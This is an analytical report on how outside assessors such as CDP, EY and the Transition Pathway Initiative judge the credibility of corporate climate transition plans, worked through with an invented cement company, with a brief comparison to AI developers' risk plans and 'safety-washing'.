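# How credible corporate climate transition plans have been, and what that predicts for compulsory AI risk plans

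## What a climate transition plan is, and what makes one credible

A climate transition plan sets out how and by when a company will change its operations, spending and business model to meet its emissions targets. It covers the years ahead, often to 2050, whereas ordinary sustainability reports mostly record past performance. Investors and banks use these plans to judge how exposed a company is to the move away from fossil fuels, and outside assessors have spent several years testing whether the plans are credible. AI developers now publish documents on how they will control severe risks from their models. The assessors' findings are relevant to these documents because climate plans are an older case of companies writing down what they will do about a harm they help to cause.

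### A plan worked through

Tarn Cement, an invented company, makes 6 million tonnes of cement a year. In 2025, the baseline year for measuring later cuts, its greenhouse gas emissions are 5 million tonnes. Of these, 3.6 million tonnes are Scope 1 emissions, which come from a company's own operations. Tarn's kilns burn coal, and the limestone inside them gives off carbon dioxide as it turns into clinker, the main ingredient of cement. Another 0.4 million tonnes are Scope 2 emissions, which come from the energy a company buys, in Tarn's case electricity. The remaining 1 million tonnes are Scope 3 emissions, which come from a company's suppliers and from the use of its products. Tarn's come mostly from suppliers and haulage.

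In other industries, most emissions are Scope 3. They make up over 85% of a typical oil and gas company's footprint, according to Sustainable Fitch's *Beyond net zero*, a review of about 40 companies and other entities in heavy industry and energy. Around a quarter of those reviewed left Scope 3 out of their net zero targets, so a reader has to check which emissions a target covers before comparing its percentage with another target's.

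Tarn's plan sets interim targets for 2030 and 2035 and a final target for 2050.

| Million tonnes a year | 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scopes 1 and 2 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Scope 3 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The 2050 figures are part of a net zero target, a pledge to cut emissions to near zero by a set year and balance the rest with removals. Tarn would still emit 0.3 million tonnes in 2050 and would have to remove the same amount from the air. An offset, by contrast, is a credit that a company buys for emissions cut or removed elsewhere and counts against its own. Tarn could claim its 2030 figure by buying a million credits a year, without cutting its own emissions. EFRAG's *ESRS E1* (2026), the European Union's reporting standard on climate change, does not allow companies to count credits or removals towards emission reduction targets. A company that reports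 a separate net zero target must explain how it will permanently neutralise its remaining emissions.

The measures have to add up to the targets. By 2030 Tarn will replace some of its clinker with other minerals (saving 0.5 million tonnes), burn waste-derived fuel instead of coal (0.2 million) and buy wind power (0.3 million). A carbon capture unit at its largest plant will save another million tonnes by 2035. Tarn has budgeted €600 million over ten years, including €450 million for the capture unit. The board approves the plan, one executive is responsible for it, and part of the chief executive's bonus depends on the 2030 target. Every year Tarn publishes its emissions and spending against the plan and pays for assurance, an independent check of its statements.

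EFRAG also asks for a plan's main assumptions, its dependencies, and the "locked-in" emissions from long-lived assets, any of which could make the plan fail. Tarn's capture unit depends on a pipeline and a storage site that other companies have not yet built. A kiln it rebuilds in 2028 could still be running in 2060.

Even the form of a target can hide a rise in total emissions. Suppose Tarn promised only to cut its emissions per tonne of cement by 20%, and its output grew by 30%. Its total emissions would rise by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04) even though it had kept its promise. Under the EU standard, a company with only a per-tonne target must therefore also publish the total emissions that target implies, even if they rise.

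### Three meanings of "credible"

A credible plan meets a stated set of criteria, but the criteria in use test different things. Some test whether the company has disclosed everything asked for. Others test whether its targets are steep enough, or whether it will probably do what it has written. A figure for the share of "credible" plans means little unless the reader knows which of these the assessor tested.

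Completeness is the easiest to check, because the assessor needs only the document and a list of what it should contain. CDP, which runs a large environmental questionnaire for companies, sorts respondents by how many of 23 indicators they disclose against. NewClimate Institute (2023), a research group that rates large companies' climate claims, scores completeness under "transparency", the extent to which a company publishes what a reader needs, and separately scores "integrity", the quality of the approach itself.

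To test ambition, an assessor needs an external benchmark, usually 1.5°C alignment, which means that a company's emissions path is consistent with a sector path modelled to hold warming to 1.5°C. For cement, such a path might allow 0.36 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of product in 2035 (an invented figure). Tarn's target of 2 million tonnes, spread over 6 million tonnes of cement, works out at 0.33, so it passes. A target of a 10% cut would work out at 0.60 and fail. The result also depends on how modellers divide the remaining allowable emissions among sectors and years.

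Judging how likely a company is to deliver its plan requires a forecast, which an assessor can't make from the plan's text alone. Klein, Polzin and Urbach (2026), in *Planning to fail?*, define credibility as the match between a company's stated climate objectives and its observable financial behaviour. Other researchers add conditions beyond the company's control. Altiorem's *Assessing the credibility of a company’s transition plan*, a summary of a framework for assessors, lists governance, skills and investment capacity inside the company, and regulation, infrastructure and technology outside it. Most assessments handle the outside conditions poorly. *A framework for assessing and managing dependencies in corporate transition plans* points out that assessors usually treat a plan as a self-contained document, as if its success depended only on what the company wrote. For example, an assessor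 could give Tarn full marks for its capture unit without asking who will build the pipeline.

With small changes, Tarn's plan could do well on some tests and badly on others. If Tarn published every item on the list but aimed for a 10% cut by 2035, its plan would be complete but unambitious. The EU standard allows this, because a company whose targets fall short of 1.5°C has to explain how they compare with the reference path but can keep them. The plan would also do very well on delivery, since the wind contract and the fuel switch would meet the target on their own, so a high rate of met targets can be a sign that the targets were easy.

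Now suppose that Tarn keeps its 50% target but never funds the capture unit. The plan is still ambitious enough, but Tarn will probably fail to deliver it. Real companies often give outsiders no way to rule this out. Klein and colleagues studied 411 listed companies in industries such as steel, cement, and oil and gas. About 31% had targets in line with a 1.5°C path for 2027/28, 23% for 2035 and 38% for 2050. The share is lowest for 2035, in the period when the expensive rebuilding has to happen. Among cement makers, the aligned share rose from 23% for 2027/28 to 65% for 2050, so many of them promise more for a date when their present managers will have left office. Outside the electricity sector, fewer than 5% of companies disclosed that their capital spending matched their climate targets. Insurance Journal's *Most Corporate Climate Transition Plans Aren’t Credible, Study Finds* (2025)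 reported a similar finding from the Transition Pathway Initiative, a research centre at the London School of Economics. In its wider sample of 2,000 companies, 2% had disclosed plans to shift capital away from high-carbon assets or to align spending with their long-term goals.

These figures measure disclosure, and a company that reports no spending may still have budgeted for its plan. Tarn might fund its capture unit in full and publish almost nothing about it. Its plan would then fail on completeness, even though Tarn would be quite likely to deliver it. Some companies deliberately say less about their climate targets or actions to avoid scrutiny or legal risk. This practice, called greenhushing, makes a count of published plans a poor guide to what companies are doing.

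### How far published criteria agree

There is broad agreement on what a plan should contain. *Decoding corporate climate transition plans* (2025) compared 14 frameworks, which together contain over 1,400 separate disclosure requests, and grouped these requests into 13 components and 38 sub-components. It found strong convergence on the core elements and a growing demand that companies tie their climate strategy to business planning, finance and governance. However, the frameworks have no common definition of a transition plan.

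Climateworks Centre's *Guide to credibility for corporate climate transition plans*, written for Australian companies and their investors, draws on 34 existing resources and arrives at seven criteria with 31 sub-criteria. A credible plan, on this account, has:

- ambitious and robust emissions targets, covering Scopes 1 and 2 and the relevant parts of Scope 3
- a feasible action plan
- emissions reductions ahead of carbon credits
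- alignment with the company's strategy and finances
- supportive engagement on policy and with stakeholders
- strong governance, with incentives for the board and executives
- continuous review and disclosure

The list covers all three meanings of "credible" without separating them. Targets concern ambition, the action plan and the finances mostly concern delivery, and review and disclosure mostly concern completeness. One of the guide's principles is that plans should be both sufficiently ambitious and feasible. These requirements can conflict, since a steeper target is usually harder to meet. Two assessors could accept all seven criteria and still disagree about Tarn because they give different weight to the unbuilt pipeline.

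The agreement among the fourteen frameworks is also weaker evidence of what makes a plan work than their number suggests, because their writers borrow from one another. OneStop ESG's *UK Transition Plan Taskforce Framework* (2026) describes one example. A taskforce set up by the British finance ministry published its framework in 2023, the foundation behind the international accounting standards took over the materials in 2024, and the foundation's sustainability board drew on them in its 2025 guidance.

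Frameworks for transition plans agree less as their recommendations become more specific. Sustainable Fitch reviewed six mainstream frameworks containing around 200 recommendations in total. All six cover financial resources such as capital spending, but only three recommend targets consistent with 1.5°C. The others refer more loosely to the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. Exponential Roadmap Initiative's *Transition plan elements mapping* (2026) counts 11 frameworks that cover how a company will align its investments with its targets, seven that cover lobbying, five that cover historic emissions and legacy assets, and two that call for a renewable energy strategy across the value chain.

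Judging a plan's quality is harder still. Exponential Roadmap Initiative's *Transition Plan Assessment Methods* (2025) compared twelve leading assessment methods and found that many describe what a plan should contain but far fewer explain how to assess it. So verdicts differ. *Assessing and validating corporate low-carbon transition strategies*, which examined the design of ten regularly updated assessments, started from the observation that they give inconsistent results for the same companies. Companies can therefore find a fairly settled checklist for writing a complete plan, but investors who want to know whether the plan is any good have to choose among assessors who disagree.

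### Which laws ask for plans

More laws require companies to disclose a climate transition plan they already have than require them to have one. The EU's 2024 directive on corporate due diligence required very large companies to adopt a plan and carry it out, but *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026) repealed that duty before it applied, on the grounds that it was disproportionate and could create legal uncertainty. Companies with more than €450 million in turnover and more than 1,000 employees must still describe their plan if climate change is material to them, or state that they have none and whether and when they expect to adopt one. The revised standard for this reporting enters into force on 10 November 2026 and applies to financial years from 1 January 2027, according to XBRL International's *Revised ESRS become law*. EU banks have been required since January 2026 to have plans for managing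 their own transition risks. The UK government committed itself to requiring FTSE 100 companies and regulated financial institutions, such as banks, insurers and pension funds, to develop and implement credible plans, and consulted on how to do so in *Climate-related transition plan requirements*. By August 2026 it had not decided whether to impose the duty, OneStop ESG reported, while the financial regulator had proposed that listed companies say whether they have published a plan and, if not, explain why. Most jurisdictions have no rules specific to transition plans, according to IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators. Most of the evidence on credibility therefore concerns plans that companies wrote voluntarily.

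### From greenwashing to safety-washing

Greenwashing means public claims that make a company's environmental conduct or prospects look better than they are. Tarn could greenwash without saying anything false, by publishing an accurate plan for a 10% cut and then advertising itself as a climate leader. In the study of organisations, decoupling means a gap between an organisation's formal policy and what it does. If Tarn's board approved the capture unit and then spent the money on another coal-fired kiln, its policy and conduct would have decoupled, whether or not anyone had meant to mislead. Evidence that a company's claims are misleading therefore does not establish that it has departed from its policy, or vice versa.

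Writers on AI safety coined "safety-washing", by analogy with greenwashing, to describe presenting AI work or policy as making systems safer when it does little to reduce risk. Critics often apply the term to AI risk plans, in which developers state how they will assess and limit severe risks from their models. Developers often call these plans frontier safety frameworks, and outside assessors have begun to grade them much as others grade climate plans.

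The three meanings of "credible" also apply to AI risk plans. A plan can cover every topic on a regulator's list and still tolerate too much risk, or it can set strict limits that the developer drops once a rival releases a stronger model. Measurement is harder, because severe AI risk has no unit like the tonnes an outsider can use to compare Tarn's emissions with its targets.

One prediction about compulsory AI risk plans is that they will lead to safety-washing, in which developers publish tidy documents without changing their conduct. Low completeness scores for climate plans would lend this prediction little support, since a legal duty to disclose might well fix the gaps. Weak targets and broken promises would be stronger evidence, particularly if they persisted after disclosure or planning became compulsory. The voluntary record could mislead in either direction. Companies that volunteer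 a plan are probably keener than those a law has to force, which would make compulsory plans worse on average, but a law can also bring penalties and outside checks that voluntary plans lack.

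## Disclosure counts: the CDP questionnaire and reviews of company reports

The most widely quoted figures on the credibility of climate transition plans come from the questionnaire that CDP, a charity, sends to companies every year. Investors and large corporate customers back the request, and many use CDP's scores when choosing investments and suppliers. Answering is voluntary, but shareholders press companies to disclose their plans, as Reggiori Wilkes noted in *Fewer than one in 200 companies have credible climate plans, says CDP*. Over 24,800 companies answered in 2024, according to CDP's *Companies Save US$54bn Through Low-Carbon Action* (2025), including most members of the main stock indices and many smaller firms. CDP's percentages leave out companies that ignore the request, so they probably make business as a whole look better than it is.

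### How CDP scores the answers

CDP calls the questions that bear on a transition plan "key indicators". It used 24 in 2021, 21 in both 2022 and 2023, and 23 in 2025. CDP's *Planos de Transição Climática*, a web page with the 2025 results, sorts the 23 indicators into nine elements. It also puts each company in one of four tiers: "few" for up to 7 indicators, "some" for 8 to 15, "many" for 16 to 22, and "all" for 23.

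| Element | Indicators in 2025 | Companies passing in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks and opportunities | 4 | 32% |
| Governance | 3 | 24% |
| Policy engagement | 1 | 19% |
| Scenario analysis | 1 | 18% |
| Emissions accounting with verification | 4 | 9% |
| Supply chain and low-carbon initiatives | 3 | 8% |
| Strategy | 2 | 7% |
| Targets | 3 | 4% |
| Financial planning | 2 | 3% |

Some indicators are much harder to meet than others. Under the 2022 rules, set out in CDP's *Are Companies Developing Credible Climate Transition Plans?* (2023), a company met the Scope 1 indicator just by giving a figure for its emissions. To pass on strategy, a company needed a public plan aligned with 1.5°C and a defined way for shareholders to comment on it. Of the 4,100 organisations that reported a 1.5°C plan that year, only 1,751 had both. To pass on financial planning, a company had to state what share of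 its spending or revenue was aligned with 1.5°C in the current year, in 2025 and in 2030, and explain how it had calculated this.

A complete answer can still describe a weak plan. The financial planning rules set no minimum share, so Tarn Cement, the invented company, could pass by reporting that 2% of its capital spending was aligned. In 2024, 94% of companies with plans listed dependencies, which are outside conditions such as Tarn's pipeline, and 67% mentioned infrastructure. But CDP's criteria do not test whether the infrastructure will exist. Companies also write their own answers, and only two elements involve outside checks. A company needs third-party verification of its figures to pass on emissions accounting. It can pass on targets through validation by the Science Based Targets initiative, which reviews companies' targets independently, but CDP also offers a route without it.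 CDP wrote that the 2022 count evaluated disclosure and did not assess companies' actual transition.

A company fails the targets element if its target is not aligned with 1.5°C, however fully it describes that target, so CDP is testing ambition as well as completeness. In 2021, 5% of fossil fuel companies met every indicator, which put them among the leading industries. CDP then tightened its 1.5°C requirements, and in 2022 only one of 271 fossil fuel companies passed. CDP called this a decrease in transparency, but the stricter rule is at least as likely to explain the drop, since an oil company can be open about a target that is too weak.

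CDP's definition of a credible plan includes more than its count measures. In a technical note, CDP (2023) asks for a time-bound plan that halves emissions by 2030 and reaches net zero by 2050. The plan should contain measurable indicators that the company tracks regularly, appear in its mainstream filings and leave out nothing material. A reader would need the plan itself and some knowledge of the business to judge that last condition. The definition can also be stricter than a sector path. In the earlier example, Tarn's 2035 target passed the cement path, but its plan cuts Scope 1 and 2 emissions by only 25% by 2030, and CDP asks for half.

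### The counts from 2021 to 2025

The figures for 2021 come from CDP's *Are Companies Being Transparent in Their Transition?* (2022) and those for 2023 from CDP's *The State of Play* (2024). The percentages in the last two columns were calculated from CDP's totals, except for "under 1%", which is CDP's own figure.

| Year of answers | Companies answering | With a plan | Indicators | Met all | Share of all answering | Share of those with a plan |
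|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 13,100 | 4,002 | 24 | 135 | 1.0% | 3.4% |
| 2022 | 18,603 | 4,100 | 21 | 81 | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| 2023 | 23,195 | 5,906 | 21 | 140 | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| 2025 | not given | 32% | 23 | not given | at most 0.3% | under 1% |

CDP's release on the 2024 answers gives no count of companies that met every indicator.

The two best-known figures in this series have different denominators. The 0.4% from the count CDP published in early 2023 is a share of all organisations that answered, including thousands that had never claimed to have a plan. The "fewer than 1%" for 2025 is a share of companies with plans. Because 32% of companies had one, at most 0.32% of all those answering can have met every indicator. If about as many companies answered in 2025 as in 2024, that is fewer than 80 companies. Among companies with plans, the share meeting every indicator fell from 2.0%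 in 2022 to under 1% in 2025. Comparing 0.4% directly with "fewer than 1%" hides this fall and could suggest that little had changed, or even that plans had improved.

The 32% is itself uncertain, because *From Ambition to Action* (Brasil, 2026), an article on CDP's site, puts the global share of disclosers with a plan at 49% in 2025. Neither page gives the number of companies behind its percentage, so the two figures can't be reconciled. Using 49% would raise the maximum share of companies meeting every indicator from about 0.3% to 0.5%.

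Stricter criteria on 1.5°C alignment explain the drop from 135 companies to 81 between 2021 and 2022, according to CDP. It had also changed its main question from whether a company had a "low-carbon transition plan" to whether it had one aligned with 1.5°C, so the drop is not evidence that plans got worse. The results for financial planning show how much such changes matter. In 2021, 71% of companies passed on this element, because most of them only had to name one area of their finances that climate issues had influenced and explain how. The following year CDP asked all of them for the aligned share of spending or revenue, and 3% passed.

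The years 2022 and 2023 are the easiest to compare because CDP used the same 21 indicators in both. The number of companies meeting every indicator rose from 81 to 140, even though CDP had made the governance and policy engagement elements harder to meet. Some companies had therefore probably improved their disclosure, perhaps by more than the count suggests. But the 140 were only 0.6% of the companies that answered, and only 33 of the 81 companies from 2022 met every indicator again in 2023.

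A change in criteria can look like a change in conduct, as the new governance rule shows. The old rule required a company to describe its incentives for managing climate issues. The new one required at least one senior manager's incentives to depend on performance against the transition plan. CDP was tracking companies that had promised in 2021 to write plans. Among those that had fully reported their emissions but had not yet met the governance and risk criteria, the share meeting the incentives requirement fell from 82% to 8% in a year. CDP attributes the fall mainly to the new rule.

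Between 2023 and 2025, CDP merged its climate and nature questions into one form and raised the number of indicators from 21 to 23. The two extra indicators alone would not explain the fall in the last column. If 80% of passing companies met each of them, the share passing would fall from 2.4% to about 1.5%, still above CDP's "fewer than 1%". Either the new indicators were harder to meet than that, CDP tightened other criteria, or the answers got worse. Worse answers are the least likely cause, because the share of companies passing rose in eight of the nine elements between 2024 and 2025.

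There are also signs of improvement lower down the scale. In 2025, 47% of companies met at least eight indicators, up from about 30% in the equivalent tiers in 2023. CDP says the 15% share of companies meeting "many" or "all" indicators is a record. However, about 16% of companies met at least 80% of the indicators in 2021, a higher threshold than the 67% that now counts as "many", though the criteria were looser then.

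The series can't be read as a trend because CDP never held the test constant. CDP said in its technical note that its disclosure requests would change every year. The series is still evidence of a modest improvement between 2022 and 2023, and the tiers suggest that more companies now give partial detail.

### Why so few companies meet every indicator

A test that requires companies to meet every indicator produces low pass rates even when most companies meet each one. If 80% of companies met each of the 23 indicators, and meeting one were independent of meeting the others, about 0.6% (0.8²³) would meet them all. With 21 indicators, 0.9% would, so adding two would cut the pass rate by about a third without any company changing its plan. If 95% met each of the 23, 31% would meet them all. The same caution applies to other checklists, such as Net Zero Tracker's integrity criteria for companies'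 net zero targets, or counts of the items that companies include in EU reports.

This arithmetic doesn't fully explain CDP's low early results, because far fewer than 80% of companies passed the hardest elements. In 2022, 581 organisations, about 3%, gave figures for aligned spending or revenue and explained their method, and 672, about 4%, passed on targets. These two elements alone would have kept the overall pass rate below 4%, even if every company had passed all the others.

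Companies that do well on one element tend to do well on others. In 2022, 81 of 18,603 companies passed all nine. If the results had been independent of one another, the share passing would have been the product of the nine percentages in the first table, or about two in a billion. Most companies failed on the financial or target questions, but even among the 581 that gave full financial figures, only about one in seven met every indicator.

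Financial planning had become a smaller obstacle by 2025, when 17% of companies passed this element, up from 5% in 2023. CDP's 2025 results name supply chain engagement as an element that has stayed low but give no pass rate for it, so the main obstacle is now harder to identify. The rise to 17% also doesn't show that companies have funded their plans. CDP's release on the 2024 answers, which drew on nearly 12,000 companies, reported that 72% had initiatives to cut emissions but only 11% disclosed any capital spending aligned with their transition strategy. Klein et al. and the Transition Pathway Initiative found even lower shares when they looked for spending that matched companies' targets.

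Many more companies pass on the same answers when the threshold is lower. In CDP's *1.5°C still the goal* (2024), a press release on the 2023 results, 39% of companies with plans met at least 14 of the 21 indicators, while about 2% met all of them. The 39% may be slightly too high, because it is based on 2,329 companies, the total in CDP's top two tiers, and some of those companies may not have had a plan. Oliver Wyman and CDP Europe's *Stepping Up* used another standard. About half of the European companies that responded said they had a plan aligned with 1.5°C, but fewer than 5% showed what the study called advanced readiness.

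The figures also depend on which companies are in the sample. In 2023, 22 of the 274 companies that answered from the FTSEurofirst 300, an index of large European companies, met every indicator (8%). In the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, 3 of 429 did. Among 1,717 companies in a worldwide share index, 73 did (about 4%), compared with 0.6% of all companies that answered. Laws on transition plans mostly apply to large companies, and the overall figure is too low for them. It also includes companies new to the questionnaire. CDP's sample grew by a quarter from the year before, but 137 of the 140 companies that met every indicator in 2023 had also answered in 2022.

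CDP's follow-up of companies that promise to write a plan avoids some of these problems because it tracks the same companies over time. It followed 1,343 companies that said in 2021 that they would have a plan within two years. By 2023, 44% reported having one, and 25 companies, under 2% of the group, met every indicator. Of the companies that made the same promise in 2023 and kept answering, 41% had a plan by the time of the 2025 questionnaire, and 52% said they were still on track to have one by the end of that year. CDP presents these rates as a sign that disclosure strengthens accountability, but more than half of the 2021 group, the only one whose two years had fully passed, missed their own deadline for writing a plan, a much easier task than cutting emissions.

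### EY's review of company reports

EY, an accounting and consulting firm, also reviews climate plans, but it reads what companies publish instead of sending them a questionnaire. Its 2026 Global Climate Action Barometer covered 611 companies in 41 countries and 14 sectors. According to OKdiario's *Sólo una de cada cinco grandes empresas españolas tiene un plan*, 41% of the companies (about 250) claimed to have a climate transition plan, and 20% (about 120) had one that EY judged executable. The newspaper's headline applies the one-in-five figure to large Spanish companies, but this edition of the barometer has no results by country.

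EY expects an executable plan to cover seven areas:

- governance
- emissions targets
- long-term goals aligned with the Paris Agreement
- the measures that will cut emissions
- a shift towards sustainable products
- funding
- the assumptions and dependencies behind the plan

Most companies (88%) described their measures in detail, most often energy efficiency, but 60% did not disclose how they would fund their plan. Three-quarters of boards supervised climate risk, but only 35% followed progress towards the company's targets. Executable plans were rare in the industries most exposed to the transition, with only 4% of oil and gas companies and 3% of metals and mining companies having one.

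About half of the companies that claimed a plan therefore met EY's criteria, while fewer than 1% of those with plans met CDP's. CDP's longer checklist could explain much of that gap. If 80% of companies passed each item, independently of the others, 21% would pass all seven of EY's items but only 0.6% would pass all 23 of CDP's. The 21% is close to EY's 20% only by coincidence, because pass rates in the real data vary widely. Like CDP, EY mostly measures what companies disclose.

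EY also picked its companies for the quality of the climate information they publish, so its 20% is probably higher than a random sample of large companies would produce. A UN Global Compact survey of 1,955 organisations in Spain, which OKdiario also reports, found that barely one in ten had a formal transition plan. The comparison is rough because that survey covered a broader range of organisations in a single country.

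EY's commercial interest could have the opposite effect. It sells climate and sustainability services, and the heads of that business signed the foreword to the barometer, which promotes an EY framework for valuing climate adaptation. A large gap between claimed and executable plans is good for a firm that helps companies close it, and EY judges which plans are executable. CDP has a similar but weaker interest. Brasil manages CDP's customer accounts, and Brasil's article ends by recommending the calls in which CDP staff explain companies' scores and gaps to them.

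EY's earlier editions can't be used to show a trend either, because their samples differ. In 2024, CIR Magazine's *‘Slow crawl’ on corporate climate action risks global goals* reported that the same 41% of companies had plans, but in a sample of more than 1,400. EY's *Gaps in businesses’ climate action plans slow progress on net-zero goals* (2026) puts the share in the 2025 edition at two-thirds. That edition, EY's *Global Climate Action Barometer* (2025), selected 857 companies that had led the previous year's review on ambition, disclosure and risk management. Many had already said they had a transition plan, so the share with plans was almost certain to be high.

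## Benchmarks by outside assessors: the Transition Pathway Initiative and others

CDP can score only the companies that fill in its questionnaire, and EY picked companies that already published good climate information. Other assessors choose companies without asking them and grade their public disclosures. The Transition Pathway Initiative (TPI), an investor group led by pension funds and other asset owners, has one of the broadest of these benchmarks. The TPI Centre at the London School of Economics (LSE) designs the method and publishes the results.

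Companies cannot opt out of the centre's assessments, according to LSE's *Are big companies doing enough to meet climate goals?* (2026), an interview with Ali Amin, who manages the centre's corporate report. The centre selects companies by market value and carbon footprint, so its figures include many that might have ignored a questionnaire. A company that keeps its climate plans to itself, a practice known as greenhushing, will score badly because it gets no credit for them.

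TPI gives companies two scores. The London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG) collects the data for the first, Management Quality, and grades companies using the centre's method. The centre's staff calculate the second, Carbon Performance. LSEG's index business helps fund the centre and bases a series of share indices on TPI data, so LSEG has a commercial interest in investors using the scores, but no obvious reason to want them high or low.

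### How TPI scores a company

Management Quality covers how a company governs its emissions and climate risks. Its 23 questions fall into six levels (Dietz, Amin and colleagues, 2024, *TPI State of Transition Report 2024*).

| Level | Name | What the questions cover |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unaware | Whether the company acknowledges climate change as a significant issue |
| 1 | Awareness | Recognising climate change as a risk or opportunity; a policy commitment to act |
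| 2 | Building capacity | Any emissions target; disclosure of Scope 1 and 2 emissions |
| 3 | Integrated into operational decision-making | Board responsibility; a target with a number; some Scope 3 emissions; the material Scope 3 emissions; verified emissions data; a process for climate risks; support for climate policy |
| 4 | Strategic assessment | Long-term targets; executive pay; climate in company strategy; scenario planning; an internal carbon price; actions to meet targets |
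| 5 | Transition planning and implementation | Quantified measures; the role of offsets and removals; ending capital spending on carbon-intensive assets; matching capital spending to targets; climate policy and trade association membership |

A company reaches a level only by passing every question on the levels below it. A company on Level 3 has passed the five questions on Levels 0 to 2, but it may have failed most of the seven on Level 3. A company on Level 5 may likewise have failed most of the questions on that level.

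None of the 23 questions covers whether a target is steep enough, so Tarn Cement would get the same Management Quality score with a 10% target as with a 50% one. At Level 5 it would do well on quantified measures, but rebuilding a coal-fired kiln in 2028 would probably make it fail the question on carbon-intensive assets. Management Quality mainly tests completeness, and only the Level 5 questions come close to testing whether a company will carry out its plan.

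Carbon Performance tests how ambitious a company's targets are. The centre uses the company's disclosed emissions and targets to plot the path of its emissions intensity, or emissions per unit of output, such as a tonne of cement. It then compares this path with three benchmark paths for the sector, which are consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C, keeping it below 2°C, and meeting countries' pledges.

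A company's result can depend on the year being assessed. Tarn's 2035 target passed the invented cement path described earlier. Its plan cuts emissions from 0.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of cement in 2025 to 0.50 in 2030, which would put it at about 0.57 in 2028 if the fall is even. If the path allowed only 0.52 in 2028 (another invented figure), Tarn would fail the short-term test.

### What TPI found in 2025

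*State of the corporate transition 2025* (Amin, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) graded the Management Quality of 2,000 companies, which together made up about three-quarters of the world's listed shares by value. The average score was Level 3, roughly the same as in 2024, even though the sample had grown by about 1,000 companies that tended to be smaller or from emerging markets and scored lower.

The centre plans to extend Management Quality to about 10,000 companies but has postponed the release until later in 2026. Its latest corporate scores come from TPI Centre's *Publication of updated TPI MQ data and upcoming fivefold expansion in 2026* (2025), a December update covering about 2,000 companies. In that update, 18% of the companies were on Levels 0 to 2 (down from 22% a year earlier), 55% on Level 3 (unchanged) and 27% on Levels 4 and 5 (up from 24%).

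Much of the crowding at Level 3 is due to one question, on corporate policy engagement. The investors who advise TPI (2025) reported that only 27% of companies passed it, while 43% disclosed the Scope 3 emissions the method asks for and at least 60% passed each of the other questions on that level. Because a company must pass all seven questions to move up, at most 27% could have been on Levels 4 or 5 at the time. Many companies on Level 3 may therefore manage climate issues fairly fully but have a poor record on lobbying.

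According to TPI Centre's *Publicly-listed companies lack credible climate transition plans* (2025), the press release for the report, less than 10% of companies met "any" of the Level 5 questions in 2025. This probably means that less than 10% passed each question, since Dietz and colleagues had used similar wording the year before for a figure of under 5% on "any individual" question. The share passing at least one could then be well above 10%. Russell (2025), in *TPI Ltd. Chair's reflection on the State of the Corporate Transition 2025*, confirmed that no company met all five.

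The lowest pass rates were for capital spending. 2% of companies had aligned it with their long-term targets, a share that had not improved between 2023 and 2024, according to TPI's advisers. Under 1% were phasing out spending on carbon-intensive assets. Amin suggested in the interview with LSE that companies hold back because they have no market signal that such an investment would be safe and leave them competitive. If he is right, some companies have targets that their managers are not yet confident enough to fund.

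TPI used Carbon Performance to grade 554 companies in 12 high-emitting sectors, a smaller group because the work takes longer. Of these, 30% had a 2050 target aligned with 1.5°C, up from 9% in 2020. The share that met neither the 1.5°C nor the below 2°C benchmark for 2050 fell from 82% to 56%, but for 2027–28 and for 2035, about three-quarters still met neither. The 2024 report had also put 1.5°C alignment for 2050 at 30%, in a sample of 409, so most of the improvement had happened by then.

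The 2025 report also compared targets with past performance. Between 2020 and 2023 the average carmaker or electricity company cut its emissions intensity nearly five times as fast as the average cement or steel company, and oil and gas companies made the slowest progress of all. Most sectors would have to speed up to meet their targets. TPI also found that many companies plan to rely on unproven technologies. Past cuts are an imperfect guide to future ones, because a cement plant's emissions may barely change for years and then drop when a carbon capture unit opens. But a company that has made slow progress and depends on unproven technology can meet its target only if it cuts emissions faster and the technology works.

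It is less clear whether companies with good management scores go on to cut their emissions. Dietz and colleagues found tentative evidence that they do in the short term, partly from a study of more than 2,000 companies by the index provider FTSE Russell, but said the relationship was not fully robust. Companies on higher levels were also more likely to have aligned targets, though these are only promises to cut emissions. The weak link matters for AI risk plans because their assessors also grade stated procedures and have even less evidence to check them against.

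### Why delay matters

Two companies can promise net zero by the same year and cause very different amounts of warming before then. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for a long time, so warming depends roughly on the total ever emitted. The date emissions stop matters only because it affects that total.

Suppose two companies each emit 100 units a year and promise to reach zero in 25 years. The first cuts its emissions in a straight line and emits 1,250 units in total (25 × 100 ÷ 2). The second emits 1,500 units over 15 flat years and another 500 as it falls steadily to zero over the next ten. Its total is 2,000 units, or 60% more. To keep to 1,250 units after ten flat years, the second company would have to reach zero in the next five, because it would have only 250 units left. After twelve and a half flat years, it would already have emitted all 1,250.

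Both companies get the same mark if only the final year is tested. TPI therefore also adds up the yearly values on each company's emissions path from 2020 to 2050 and compares the total with the benchmark's. If a benchmark allowed 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of cement over three years, the budget would be 1.5. A company that stayed at 0.8 would reach 2.4 and exceed the budget by 60%.

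On this measure, the 554 companies are set to exceed their 1.5°C budget by 61% and their 2°C budget by 13%. Aluminium, oil and gas, and coal mining are furthest off track. Shipping is the only sector within its 1.5°C budget, mainly because two large companies have relatively ambitious net zero targets.

The 61% refers to emissions per unit of output rather than total tonnes, so total emissions could overshoot by more if companies grow or by less if they shrink. In the 2024 edition, which arrived at the same 61%, Dietz and colleagues weighted companies by market value, which gives a highly valued company more influence than a less valuable one with larger emissions. The calculation also assumes that companies will meet their targets, so the overshoot will be larger if they miss them.

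### Why oil and gas companies do well on management and badly on targets

Oil and gas companies tend to score relatively high on Management Quality. Regulators scrutinise them, and they publish detailed information. But they rarely set ambitious targets. A key reason, Amin told LSE, is that many leave out Scope 3 emissions.

This omission can leave out most of the emissions tied to an oil company. Suppose the company emits 15 units from its own operations and energy use, and its customers emit 85 by burning what it sells. If it promises to bring the 15 units to zero by 2050, it can advertise net zero operations while the total falls by only 15%. It can still pass TPI's questions on board responsibility, verified data, Scope 3 disclosure and long-term targets, because none of them requires the target to cover the 85 units. To meet a target that did, the company would have to sell much less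 oil and gas or invest heavily in carbon capture or renewable energy.

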